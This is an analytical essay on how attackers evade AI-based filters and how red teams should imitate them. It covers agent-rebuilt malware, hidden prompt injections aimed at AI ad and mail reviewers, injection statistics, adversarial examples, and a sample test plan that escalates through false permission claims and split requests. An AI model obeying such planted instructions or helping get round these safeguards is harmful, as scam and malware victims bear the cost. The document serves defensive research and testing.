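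A malware author can install a security product on his own computer and see which of his files it flags. A spammer can open a mailbox with the same provider as his targets and check which messages reach the inbox. Chatbot users can also see which requests the model refuses, but the provider can log every refusal. If a security product works without contacting its maker, the maker doesn't learn which versions of the malware it flagged.

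Suppose a filter catches 99% of scam adverts and a scammer submits 300. If the filter's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one advert gets through is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Submitting 300 copies of the same advert wouldn't work as well, because the filter would probably block all of them or none. The scammer therefore has to vary the adverts, but can reuse any version that passes until somebody notices.

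Some attackers don't need the AI to make a mistake. One group, for example, relayed real identity checks, capturing sessions in which the face and the documents were genuine.

### Malware that agents rebuild

GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic links to the group Midnight Blizzard, automated this kind of trial and error. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone makers. Its AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware, and if so, modified and rebuilt it until it was undetected. They then put it on disposable servers, ready for use. The human operators stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

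Attackers used to need a lot of time to rebuild a tool after it was detected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a security company takes three days to detect each new version and the attackers take two weeks to rebuild it. The attackers would then have an undetected tool about 18% of the time. If agents could rebuild it in two hours, that share would rise to 97%. Detecting each version twice as fast would only lower it to 95%.

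Anthropic says that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past detections faster than defenders can develop them. It doesn't say how many rounds the agents needed, which products they tested against or whether those products used machine learning. Its account is mostly about signatures, fixed patterns that identify known malware. But the agents only needed to know whether a product had flagged the file, so attackers could use the same method against an AI classifier.

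A better defence is to look for what a rebuild can't easily change. A program that steals passwords from a browser still has to open the place where the browser keeps them, however often an agent rewrites its code. Some of GTG-20006's malware also froze the victim's security updates, which partly protected it against new detection rules.

Other attackers have used AI to disguise code. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, two malware families aimed at Ukrainian organisations, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, contain large amounts of harmless code written by a language model, probably as camouflage. LONGSTREAM has 32 instances of code that checks the computer's daylight saving status. In CANFAIL, the model included comments saying that certain blocks weren't used, which helped Google's analysts recognise the padding. Google doesn't say whether the padding lowered detection rates.

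Another malware family, HONESTCUE, prompts Gemini at runtime for ways to disguise its code. This could evade signature-based detection, but it makes the malware dependent on Google, which can cut off its access.

Attackers can also look for ordinary software flaws in the filter. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage group described in Anthropic's report, used Claude for sustained research on a major security product and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Training the product's classifier on more malware wouldn't fix those vulnerabilities.

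### Text and apps that have to pass inspection

Influence operators often try to hide that a machine wrote their text. The coordinator in Bangui told Claude to avoid its usual formatting habits, and the operator in Kenya used Claude to make batches of drafted posts sound more human. Others removed metadata and internal code names before delivering their work. Anthropic doesn't say whether they were trying to fool software or human readers, or whether any platform's detector was less likely to flag the result, so these cases are weak evidence that AI text detectors fail.

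Making articles read more naturally doesn't hide how an operation publishes them. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites in some 20 languages to a French advertising agency. The operators adjusted each article's tone for its audience, but on 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles about the Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The sites also shared hosting, and their domains were registered within a ten-week period.

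The Chinese studio behind the fake dating apps used software with a component that was active only during app-store review. This component could hide a browser that sent payments to outside processors, and it varied the names inside the code of more than 20 apps so that similarity checks wouldn't connect them. A store can counter this by rechecking apps after approval, using a device that looks like an ordinary customer's phone.

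### Hidden instructions for an AI reviewer

A filter built on a language model is also open to prompt injection from the material it screens. ITPro's *CrowdStrike says AI is officially supercharging cyber attacks* describes a phishing email with hidden text meant to confuse the AI that sorted incoming mail. CrowdStrike, the security company that reported the case, said such techniques had not yet been consistently effective at scale.

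In December 2025, Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a web page with a similar attempt to fool an AI system that reviews adverts. The page sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its code contained 24 prompt injection attempts, hidden in different ways, such as invisible text and text that appeared only after the page had loaded. In some, the attacker claimed that a compliance team had already approved the advert, a kind of pretext that people also use on chatbots.

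The scammer probably used so many because he didn't know how the reviewer would read the page. Unit 42 believes this is the first reported attempt of its kind, but it knows of no confirmed case where such an attempt worked on a deployed ad reviewer. Of the injections it found on the web, 9.5% were meant to get past content moderation.

Hiding text in an advert also leaves evidence of an attack, because an honest advertiser has no reason to include an invisible message to the AI reviewer. A separate program can look for such messages by comparing what a customer would see with what the model receives. It can't block all hidden text, because honest websites use some of it, for instance to describe pictures to blind readers.

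### How common and how effective injections are

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for nearly 4,000 known injection phrases and variants. They checked the matches and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. They call the practice widespread, though this is about eight pages in a million. The true number is higher, because the search would miss unfamiliar wording, most other languages and pages that show the instructions only to AI visitors.

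Website operators put about 81% of these injections on their own sites. Many wanted to stop AI companies from copying their content or to find out whether a visitor was a machine. Injections found through two other search services brought the total to 15,387. Of these, 502 were meant to elicit positive reviews, 48 to promote a job candidate to an AI hiring screener, and only 13 to steal data.

The researchers then tested 100 different injections on 13 models, with each page in four formats. They asked each model to summarise the page and checked whether the model followed the hidden instruction instead.

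| Format of the page | Model followed the injection | Model failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page as displayed | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full response from the web server | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The highest rate was 8%, for small models reading plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the signs that a passage was hidden, so a hidden instruction looks like part of the article. The longer formats look safer partly because they were too long for some models to process. In six runs, a model pointed out the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

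These rates were measured on summarising tasks, so we can't infer from them how often an AI reviewer would approve a scam. An 8% success rate would be poor for an attacker who had one chance to fool a particular company, but very good for one who could submit hundreds of adverts.

Google searched several versions of the same public web archive and found 32% more malicious prompt injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no counts, so the increase may be from a small base. Most of the injections were crude, including pranks and experiments, and Google saw little of the more advanced methods that researchers had published. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that the security company Forcepoint published evidence of real attacks in the same week.

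Most people who leave instructions on a web page never find out whether a model followed them, which may be one reason the instructions are so crude. Scam advertisers can see whether their adverts run, so I expect prompt injections against filters to improve faster than those on ordinary web pages.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Research on adversarial examples offers a more mathematical way to fool a classifier. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) traces this research, for neural networks, to Szegedy and colleagues. In a typical attack, the attacker starts with an input *x* that the classifier blocks and looks for a change *δ* that lowers the classifier's score, *f*(*x* + *δ*), as much as possible. He keeps the size of *δ* below a limit *ε*, often so that a person won't notice the change.

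The gradient lists how fast the score changes as each part of the input changes. The attacker changes the input slightly in the direction that lowers the score fastest, recalculates the gradient and repeats. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) explains that attackers can automate this to produce adversarial examples on a large scale.

A hypothetical email filter gives a message 5 points for each link and 2 for each urgent word, and blocks it at 12 points or more. A message with two links and two urgent words scores 14. The gradient is these two point values, so an attacker who knows it will remove a link first, which lowers the score to 9 and gets the message through. An attacker who doesn't know the gradient might remove an urgent word first. That leaves 12 points, so the filter still blocks the message and he needs a second attempt, in which he removes a link instead.

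In 2022, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from industry and universities challenged the practical importance of gradient-based methods in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. They could not identify a real-world attacker who had used gradients, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023).

Attackers have good reasons not to bother computing imperceptible changes from a model's gradients. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) points out that real attackers usually can't see inside the model and have to get past a whole system, of which the model is one part. Their changes can also be noticeable, since a scam advert can look odd as long as enough people buy the product. Altered malware or network traffic must also still work, which rules out many gradient-based changes.

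Some attacks cited as real-world examples were research. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published cases, mainly from a public catalogue kept by MITRE. In some, academics had attacked a real product without malice, and it wasn't clear who else would want to attack it. In others, the attack wouldn't have achieved a real attacker's goals.

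The newer field evidence mostly supports Apruzzese and colleagues. GTG-20006 used trial and error, as far as anyone has reported. Unit 42 classed 85.2% of the methods for bypassing a model's safeguards in the injections it studied as social engineering, such as false claims of authority. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still says there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it adds little new evidence.

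The lack of known cases is also weaker evidence than it seems. If an optimised file gets through, the victim may never notice it. If investigators find it, they may not be able to tell whether its author used gradients or repeated guesses. An attacker can also download a similar model and compute gradients on that, hoping the resulting file will also fool the real filter.

Attackers can optimise inputs without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tested optimised inputs on a deployed malware detector. It suggests that real attackers, who may not compute gradients, could make random changes, measure the results and keep the best. GTG-20006's agents did something similar, but a language model chose the changes.

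Apruzzese and colleagues still seem to be right about what attackers do. But a filter may need to withstand more than crude attacks, because agents have made persistent searching much easier than it was in 2022.

### Testing a copy of the filter

A red team should attack a copy of the filter, since tests on the live system could send fake phishing to real people or disrupt their mail. The copy needs to include the surrounding software as well as the model. The format of the page made a large difference in the experiments by Khodayari and colleagues, so testing a copy that reads plain text reveals little about a live filter that reads HTML.

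The testers use inert samples, which resemble real attacks but can't hurt anyone. An inert phishing email can link to a page that the team controls and that doesn't record passwords. An inert advert can offer an invented product and have no way to take payment.

Malware is harder to imitate, because removing the harmful part may also remove what the filter detects, and passing the file would then be correct. The team can instead train a copy of the filter to treat a particular harmless program as malware, much as a chatbot can be tested with a stand-in task. Testers then alter the program and check whether the copy still detects it.

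The team first confirms that the copy blocks the original sample. After each change, the team checks that the sample would still be useful to an attacker, since a phishing email with the link removed may pass but can't send anyone to the fake page. To find out whether a hidden instruction works, the team submits the same advert with and without it. Testers imitating a spammer should learn only whether a message arrived, unless the test plan calls for something closer to a worst case, in which they also see the filter's score.

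One round of testing isn't enough, because real attackers change their methods after a filter blocks them. In a hypothetical example, a team tests two filters, retrains both on the samples that got through, and then lets the testers adapt again.

| Invented results: samples caught out of 100 | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Original samples | 98 | 90 |
| After the testers adapt | 30 | 70 |
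| The same adapted samples, after retraining | 97 | 93 |
| After the testers adapt again | 35 | 84 |

Filter A looks better in the first and third rows, where the testers haven't had a chance to respond. It seems to have learned to recognise particular samples. The testers got past it almost as easily the second time, while Filter B became harder to fool.

The team should give the testers the same number of attempts in each round and record how many they needed. It should also run the same set of honest messages through the filter each time, because retraining may have made Filter B block more messages of every kind.

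## Choosing an attacker to imitate and writing the test plan

A red team can test a pretext, a split task or a second account separately, but a real attacker tries whichever looks easiest, moves on when it fails, and stops when he runs out of money or patience. To imitate him, the team has to decide in advance who he is, what he wants and when he would give up. Banks and their regulators have had a procedure for this for over a decade.

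### What bank tests offer AI testers

UK regulators have used a scheme called CBEST since 2014 to test whether financial firms can withstand serious cyberattacks. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* explains that the firm hires outside threat analysts and penetration testers. The analysts work out who might plausibly attack the firm, support each profile with evidence and turn the profiles into scenarios, which the testers then carry out. This order is sensible because testers who choose their own attacker may pick one who uses the methods they prefer.

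Only a small control group inside the firm knows about the test. The group and the regulator agree on what the testers should try to achieve, such as reading confidential data or interrupting a service, and the group can stop the test at any time. The testers must tell the regulator if they suspect the firm of warning its security staff. The Bank of England says a test takes 9 to 12 months on average, including about 14 weeks for the attack.

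The European Central Bank (ECB) and the EU's national central banks published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in May 2018. EU law now requires significant banks to run such a test at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025).

In a TIBER-EU test, the testers try to reach flags, which are targets the bank sets beforehand. If they get stuck, the control group can give them a leg-up, such as access to an internal network, so they can test the defences behind it. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) justifies leg-ups on the grounds that a real attacker may have months to prepare and no legal or ethical limits. The control group logs each leg-up and shouldn't hand over a flag or switch off a security control.

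AI testers can't copy all of this. Testers who break into a bank can stop at the flag, just short of doing damage. A criminal who misuses an AI model does the damage elsewhere, to the people he attacks with its help, and the model's answer that would prove the testers' success may itself be dangerous. AI testers therefore need a stand-in task instead of a flag. They also need a faster procedure, because a CBEST test takes longer than Anthropic took to get from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2.

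### What the catalogues cover

MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue that Guru and colleagues used to map 832 banned accounts, helps a team describe what its attacker does to his victims. MITRE also keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems themselves, such as prompt injection. A team imitating someone who uses a chatbot to rob a company may need ATLAS to describe how he gets round the chatbot's safeguards and ATT&CK to describe the robbery. Some of the cases in ATLAS are researchers' demonstrations, so an entry there doesn't prove that criminals use the technique.

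The team should record which version of a catalogue it used. Anthropic's mapping used version 18 of ATT&CK, and defence evasion was the largest category in its data. Version 19 split that category into stealth and defence impairment, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April, so a team using version 19 would need to do some reclassifying before comparing its count with Anthropic's.

Anthropic has a more serious complaint about ATT&CK. Every technique the company recorded fitted a category in the catalogue, but ATT&CK had no entry for the behaviours that made the espionage group GTG-1002 the company's highest-risk case. The group's software chained the stages of an attack together, decided during the attack where to go next, and acted on those decisions without human intervention. Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories that span multiple techniques.

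MITRE has since added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques in version 20, along with a campaign covering an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October. A test plan still needs to specify separately whether a person or an AI decides the next step. An attacker who copies commands from a chatbot by hand and one who leaves an agent running all night could have identical lists of techniques, but a monitor would see very different traffic.

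### From a harm to a test plan

A team should start with a harm that someone outside the company would suffer, such as shoppers having their passwords stolen, rather than with an answer the model is supposed to refuse. Naming the victim makes it easier to say what the attacker would need to succeed.

The attacker's profile then limits what the testers may do. The Bank of England's *An Introduction to Cyber Threat Modelling* describes attackers by their goals, capabilities and usual way of working. For AI misuse, it helps to divide capabilities into skill, budget, access and patience, because different safeguards affect each. Identity checks use up attackers' budgets, repeated refusals wear down their patience, and a refusal to repair code matters most when they have little skill.

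The profile should also include the attacker's language. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) notes that most testing of AI systems is still in English, but many of the attackers in Anthropic's and Talos's reports spoke Russian, Chinese, French or Portuguese.

The published cases can then suggest which classes of tactic to include. False claims of permission are an easy choice for most profiles, since Google, Anthropic and Talos have all reported them. The requests should also fit the attacker. In Anthropic's data, accounts that used Claude to move between machines inside a victim's network had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique distinguished dangerous actors as clearly. Some of that gap may be circular, because the score includes the harm an actor could do. Targeted phishing was about as common among the highest-risk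 actors as among the lowest. So a team imitating a dangerous intruder should include requests made from inside a network, and a team imitating an ordinary criminal can spend most of its time on requests to build tools.

A good stand-in task has the same structure as the real one. If the real project has several innocent-looking parts and needs repairs, the stand-in should too. As in tests of task splitting, the team must be able to check the result, and a weaker model shouldn't be able to produce it. The safeguards must also treat the stand-in as strictly as the real task. The team can check this by asking for the stand-in openly and comparing the refusal rate with the rate for openly harmful requests.

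The two rates may be hard to match. A developer can tell a classifier to treat any subject as forbidden, but a model learns to refuse requests for malware through extensive training, and an attacker may find it much easier to persuade the model to ignore a recently added instruction. Stand-ins are therefore better for testing classifiers, monitoring and bans than for testing trained refusals.

### An invented plan for a petty criminal

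Suppose an AI company wants to know whether its coding assistant would help a petty criminal steal passwords through fake login pages. The company, the plan and the numbers are invented, but some of the choices are based on published cases.

| Part of the profile | Choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A working kit that he can sell for $1,000 | Assumption |
| Skill | Can run a program but can't repair one | The denial-of-service operator in Talos's logs |
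| Budget | $150 | Assumption |
| Access | Four ordinary accounts and one downloadable model | Number of accounts assumed; Talos saw an actor switch models after a refusal |
| Patience | Two hours an evening for three weeks; gives up after four evenings without progress | Assumption |
| Who decides the next step | The criminal, who reads each answer before he continues | Assumption |

The limits in a profile have to be consistent with each other. If the man works for 42 hours and spends $150, a $1,000 sale earns him about $20 an hour. If bans made him do everything three times, at three times the cost, he would earn about $4 an hour and would probably look for an easier way to make money. A profile in which he kept pursuing the same goal for six months would describe a different kind of attacker.

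The stand-in is a kit that collects the serial numbers of toy robots. The team sets up a closed website where software simulates 100 customers, each with a made-up serial number. The kit must show the customers a form, store what they enter and export a sorted list. It counts as working if it delivers at least 80 of the numbers. For the test accounts, the safeguards treat collecting toy-robot serial numbers as they would treat password theft. They still allow similar forms, such as one that registers washing machines for repair, because otherwise a filter could pass the test by blocking the words "serial number".

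Six employees with no programming experience play the criminal, each working alone with four accounts. Six others with similar skills build legitimate forms, to show how often the safeguards flag innocent work. Before the test, two more novices try to build the kit with only the downloadable model. If they succeed, the task is too easy to measure uplift, and the team needs a harder one.

The testers write their own messages, and the team gives them rules for what to do when something goes wrong.

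| What happens | What the tester does next |
|---|---|
| The test begins | Asks for the kit openly |
| The model refuses | Claims to own the website or to have its owner's permission |
| The model refuses again | Describes the kit in neutral words, then asks for its parts separately |
| A part doesn't work | Asks the model to repair it |
| A part stays blocked for two evenings | Takes that part to the downloadable model |
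| The company bans the account | Waits a day and continues from the next account |

The order goes roughly from least effort to most. Testers can depart from it if they think of something else a person like this might try, including anything he could find in an evening of searching the web, but they can't use specialists' methods or ask an engineer for help. They note why they departed from the order. The ECB also doesn't want testers to follow a scenario like a script, because a real attacker who meets an obstacle looks for another way.

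A tester's run ends when the kit works, the company bans the fourth account, the money runs out, four evenings pass without progress, or the three weeks are over. The control group stops the whole test if a tester's requests drift towards real passwords, if the test affects a real customer, or if investigators find a genuine attack that the test might be hiding.

A tester who loses all four accounts in the first week can't test the later safeguards. The control group can give that tester a leg-up, such as a fresh account and a half-finished kit. It records any later success separately, because the imagined criminal wouldn't have got that far.

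Three managers form the control group. At least one of them must be senior enough to stop the staff from reporting a tester to the police or warning other companies about him. The reviewers and investigators know that the company occasionally runs stand-in tests, but not when or from which accounts. They will recognise a test as soon as they read about toy robots, so the test can measure how long a case takes to reach a reviewer, but not whether the reviewer would have judged a real criminal correctly.

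Afterwards, the testers and defenders compare their logs step by step, as in a TIBER-EU test, so that the defenders can see which actions they missed. If all six testers fail, that is only limited reassurance for the company, because the result is still compatible with a true success rate as high as 39% at the usual 95% confidence level.

### Realism or the worst case

The reason to keep these limits, rather than let the company's best people use anything that works, is that real attackers mostly use simple methods. Talos found that most of the people in its logs got past safeguards with plain claims, and Majumdar and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers. An exotic finding could lead engineers to spend two months defending against an attack that only three specialists can carry out, while anybody who claims to own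 a server still gets help breaking into it.

But attackers used simple methods at a time when those methods worked. Some who met more resistance tried much harder, such as GTG-50020 in its pursuit of an unreleased Claude model, or the AI developer that tested thousands of ways to extract Claude's reasoning. Case reports also come out months after the events, so a team that relies on them alone is testing its safeguards only against months-old attacks.

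The right balance between imitating known attackers and searching for the worst case depends on the harm. The damage from password theft grows with the number of thieves, so a method that only a few specialists can use adds little damage until one of them turns it into a program anyone can run. With a biological weapon, a single success might be catastrophic, so a worst-case search is very valuable even if no known attacker has the testers' skill.

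AI teams could adopt a compromise from TIBER-EU. A TIBER-EU test normally has three scenarios, and one of them, which the ECB calls "scenario-X", can depart from the threat intelligence to try methods that the analysts expect but nobody has seen yet. Sinha and colleagues want AI testers to imitate attackers much more closely, but they also allow speculative attackers if the team states its assumptions and keeps them grounded in reality.

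Doing both kinds of test also makes each easier to interpret. If the novices in the invented plan succeed, the company has an urgent problem, whatever its specialists find. If the novices fail and the specialists succeed, the company is relying on criminals to remain as unskilled as it assumed. It can watch for signs that criminals are improving, such as a program for sale that automates what the specialists did. If both fail, the result is encouraging, but the specialists may have missed something.

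A test can also be unrealistic because it covers only the model. Majumdar and colleagues criticise AI red teams for focusing on flaws in models and neglecting the products, users and organisations around them. Sinha and colleagues point out that safe components can combine into an unsafe system, and that a system with insecure components can still be secure if it has the right controls. In the invented plan, the model might build every part of the kit, which a test of the model alone would record as a complete failure, but the company might still stop the criminal by linking his accounts.

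Majumdar and colleagues would go further and have red teams question a system at every stage, from the first idea to its retirement. They argue that red teaming was originally meant to challenge a plan before anyone carried it out, and that testing a finished product misses this purpose. Someone should certainly ask before launch whether new accounts need a coding agent that can run commands, but other people in the company can do that. A red team with so many responsibilities could easily have no time left to imitate attackers.

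Model-only tests remain useful because they are cheap and a team can repeat them after every change. Majumdar and colleagues themselves propose testing both the model and the wider system. A team might sensibly run model tests weekly and a full imitation of an attacker before a major release.

Microsoft's red team published lessons in 2025 from testing 100 generative AI products. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) summarises them: automation increases coverage, human oversight remains indispensable, and red teaming is fundamentally different from benchmarking. A benchmark is useful for comparing two models, but its fixed list of requests can't respond to a refusal as an attacker would.

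Srivastava and colleagues favour combining automated attacks with human direction. They argue that automation is faster, cheaper and more consistent than manual testing and covers more ground. These are good reasons to automate a worst-case search, but not to use automation to imitate a petty criminal, who is slow, inconsistent and short of money.

### What testers can't imitate

Testers get paid whether or not they succeed and don't risk arrest, so they may take risks that a criminal would avoid, such as continuing from an account that has already received a warning. They may also give up sooner than someone who badly needs the money. A company can imitate some of an attacker's losses by paying a bonus for a working kit and reducing it for each banned account. But the bonus may lead a tester to aim for a kit that delivers exactly 80 serial numbers and fails on any other website.

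The ECB wants highly qualified testers because a mistake could bring down a live banking system, but experts have trouble imitating low skill. An expert who plays a novice can hold back his best methods, but he will still see why a program is broken, so he will ask better questions. The invented plan therefore uses real novices. An expert must supervise them for safety without helping with the project.

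Patient attackers are hard to imitate because of the time they can spend. A state group might spend a year building a front company to obtain verified access to a model, and few red teams could justify doing the same. They can instead use a leg-up, which means giving the tester a verified account and recording that the test assumed this stage had succeeded. According to the Bank of England, CBEST tests have shown the value of starting with a malicious insider who has extensive access, because defences inside a network may be weaker than those at its edge. However, a test that starts with a leg-up does not measure how hard the verified account would have been to get.

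Automated attackers don't fit a profile written for a person. When a low-skill operator uses a capable agent, the attack draws on both the operator's skill and the agent's. The agent doesn't get bored, so the cost of running it limits how long it keeps trying. Guru and colleagues warn that low-skill actors may be able to build and run expert-level attack software, in which case the operator's own skill would be a poor guide to what he can do.

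Human testers can't reproduce an agent's traffic either, so they would never trigger a detector that looks for the pace of software like GTG-1002's. The team has to build its own agent, give it the stand-in task and run it in a closed environment. The agent should have the same accounts and budget as the attacker in the profile. It shouldn't be able to rewind a conversation after a block, and when the company bans an account, it should have to continue from the next one.

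Many real operations, such as GTG-20006's, combine human direction with automated work. The company could imitate a less capable version of such an operation by repeating its three-week test with the same novices, but having them direct an agent instead of typing every request. If they succeed much more often, the company should stop assuming that low skill limits what its attackers can do.

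## Legal and ethical limits on imitating attackers

The novices who play a password thief in the invented plan send the same requests a real thief would. The difference is that their employer has consented to the test, limited its scope and made someone accountable for it.

Testers need consent from the owner of any system they attack. An AI company can authorize attacks on its own model, filters and accounts, but not on its customers' systems or a website that a test agent happens to find. The scope sets out which systems and methods the consent covers, and for how long. It should also list what is off limits, because a tester who meets an obstacle will look for a way around it. Accountability means that a named person is responsible for the test, that logs record what each tester did, and that the company repairs any damage. An AI agent can't be accountable in this way, so the people who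 run it are responsible for what it does.

### Forbidden tactics and their substitutes

Some methods are off limits even if the AI company would agree to them, because they are illegal or harm people who haven't agreed. A red team can usually find a substitute, though it will be somewhat less realistic.

| What attackers do | What testers can do instead | What the substitute can't show |
|---|---|---|
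| Break into real organisations or defraud real people | Attack a simulated company with invented staff and data | How real victims and their security staff would react |
| Use stolen keys and accounts | Use keys and accounts that the provider issues for the test | Whether detectors rely on traits that only stolen keys have |
| Buy tools, access or data from criminals | Build an imitation from threat reports | What criminals are selling now, and how well it works |
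| Deceive outsiders | Deceive volunteers who have agreed to it | How people would respond without any warning |
| Generate illegal images | Use a harmless stand-in, or get legal authorisation first | With a stand-in, whether the model can make the illegal images |
| Obtain usable instructions for a weapon | Set a harmless problem of similar difficulty | Whether the weapon instructions would be correct |

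How much realism a red team loses by using invented targets depends on which safeguard it is testing. A classifier that screens requests for phishing emails receives nearly the same text whether the target company is real or invented. The loss is much greater if the team wants to know whether anyone would fall for the email, because simulated staff don't get tired or distracted.

Buying a jailbreaking service to find out how it works would fund the seller, and the service might run on stolen API keys. A red team can instead build its own version from descriptions provided by security firms that already monitor criminal markets. The sellers may be selling something else by the time the team finishes.

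It is harder to find a substitute for deceiving people. A bank can consent to a secret test of its own staff, but not on behalf of a supplier's help desk or the unpaid maintainer of free software it uses. A red team can instead recruit people who agree to receive some deceptive messages over the next month, without telling them which messages are deceptive, and explain the deception afterwards. People who expect a trick are harder to fool, so the results will probably understate how well the deception would work on people who don't expect one.

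### Computer-misuse law and terms of use

Under the main computer-misuse statutes, whether access is legal depends on permission. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to try to access a computer's programs or data while knowing that the access is unauthorised. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act similarly covers intentional access without authorisation. Good intentions don't replace authorisation, so a tester's main protection is written consent from the owner.

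It is less clear how these statutes apply to someone with an ordinary account who jailbreaks the model, because they have permission to use the service but not in that way. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court decided that a police officer hadn't broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by searching a database he was entitled to use, even though his purpose was forbidden. By that reasoning, breaking a provider's rules isn't necessarily hacking. But the case involved a licence-plate search, and a court might treat getting past a safeguard differently. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. This policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover a jailbreak that produces a dangerous answer, which might not count as a security flaw.

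Section 250 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, makes an organisation guilty of an offence if one of its senior managers commits it while acting within their authority. A senior manager who knowingly approves an attack on someone else's server could therefore make the company guilty too.

For most outside testers, the provider's terms of use are a more immediate problem than the criminal law. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) points out that trying to get harmful answers breaks AI developers' usage policies. Terms may also prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and a broad reading of either phrase could cover many ordinary tests. MSSP Alert, a trade publication for security companies, mentions that AI platforms have banned researchers for looking for security problems.

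A ban hurts an honest researcher more than it hurts many attackers, because the researcher uses their own name and may need the account for other work. If the researcher opens a second account to continue the test, the provider will see the same evasion it sees from attackers.

### Safe harbours for testers

AI companies often block safety research through their terms of service or by suspending people who report flaws, according to HAI, a research institute at Stanford University. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) assessed seven leading developers of generative AI and found that none gave outside researchers comprehensive protection. As a remedy, the paper proposed a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue, ban or prosecute people who test in good faith within stated rules.

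The follow-up paper by Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, asked for standard rules of engagement so that researchers would know in advance what they may do. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) explains that a provider would commit to taking no legal action unless there was evidence that a researcher had broken those rules. This is better than judging intent, because motives are hard to prove and logs can show whether the researcher stayed within the rules. Researchers with no contract need this protection most, since employees and contractors already have the provider's permission.

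One objection to a safe harbour is that attackers would abuse it by claiming to be researchers, as they already claim to be students or hired testers. That would give them another pretext if the claim made the model more willing to answer. But a promise not to sue doesn't affect the model's answers, and the provider can still block the request and investigate the account. The promise applies only afterwards, when the provider knows what the person did with the answers. Protection against bans is harder to offer, since a provider that waits to see whether someone is a researcher may leave a criminal's account open. Registering researchers in advance would help, although some would object to identifying themselves to the company they want to criticise.

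HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other organisations, launched a safe harbour for AI research on 20 January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) describes it as a framework that gives testers clear authorisation and legal protection. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, it extends HackerOne's 2022 safe harbour for conventional security research, which many organisations have adopted. Such a framework gives companies standard wording, but it protects testers only at the companies that adopt it.

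In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that protection for people who test AI models was still incomplete. OpenAI and Anthropic ran bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but these were open only to people whom the companies had accepted and who had signed confidentiality agreements. Anthropic had also opened an unpaid programme, which anyone could join, for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) explicitly excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Any legal protection those programmes promise may therefore not cover people who test a model's refusals.

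Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of these developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, so both stand to benefit from better treatment of testers. Readers can check the pair's account of the programmes' scope against the published rules.

A company's promise not to sue testers doesn't stop the state from prosecuting them or other companies from suing them. The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, has published a proposal for Congress to enable independent AI safety research. A statute could protect people who test any company's systems, even if the company would rather not be tested. It would have to define good faith precisely enough for courts to apply, whereas a company's promise can leave the term vague.

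### Testing for illegal images

An AI company's safe harbour cannot make child sexual abuse images legal. In the UK it is a crime to make, possess or distribute them, even if a model generated them. If a developer tested whether an image model could produce such images, a successful test would therefore create illegal material. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says that companies were "legally blocked" from testing for this or faced "significant legal risk" if they did. They therefore couldn't find out when their safeguards had failed or whether a fix had worked.

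In November 2025, the UK government announced a plan to let "authorised testers", including technology companies and child-safety charities, check models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026, and its sections on testing came into force two months later.

Those sections allow the Secretary of State to create a defence through regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. They protect no one until such regulations are in force. The defence would cover only people whom the Secretary of State has authorised, when they test whether a technology can produce prohibited material or investigate whether someone built or adapted it for that purpose. It could apply to offences involving extreme pornography and intimate images of adults, as well as images of children.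 The regulations may set conditions and fees, allow the government to suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

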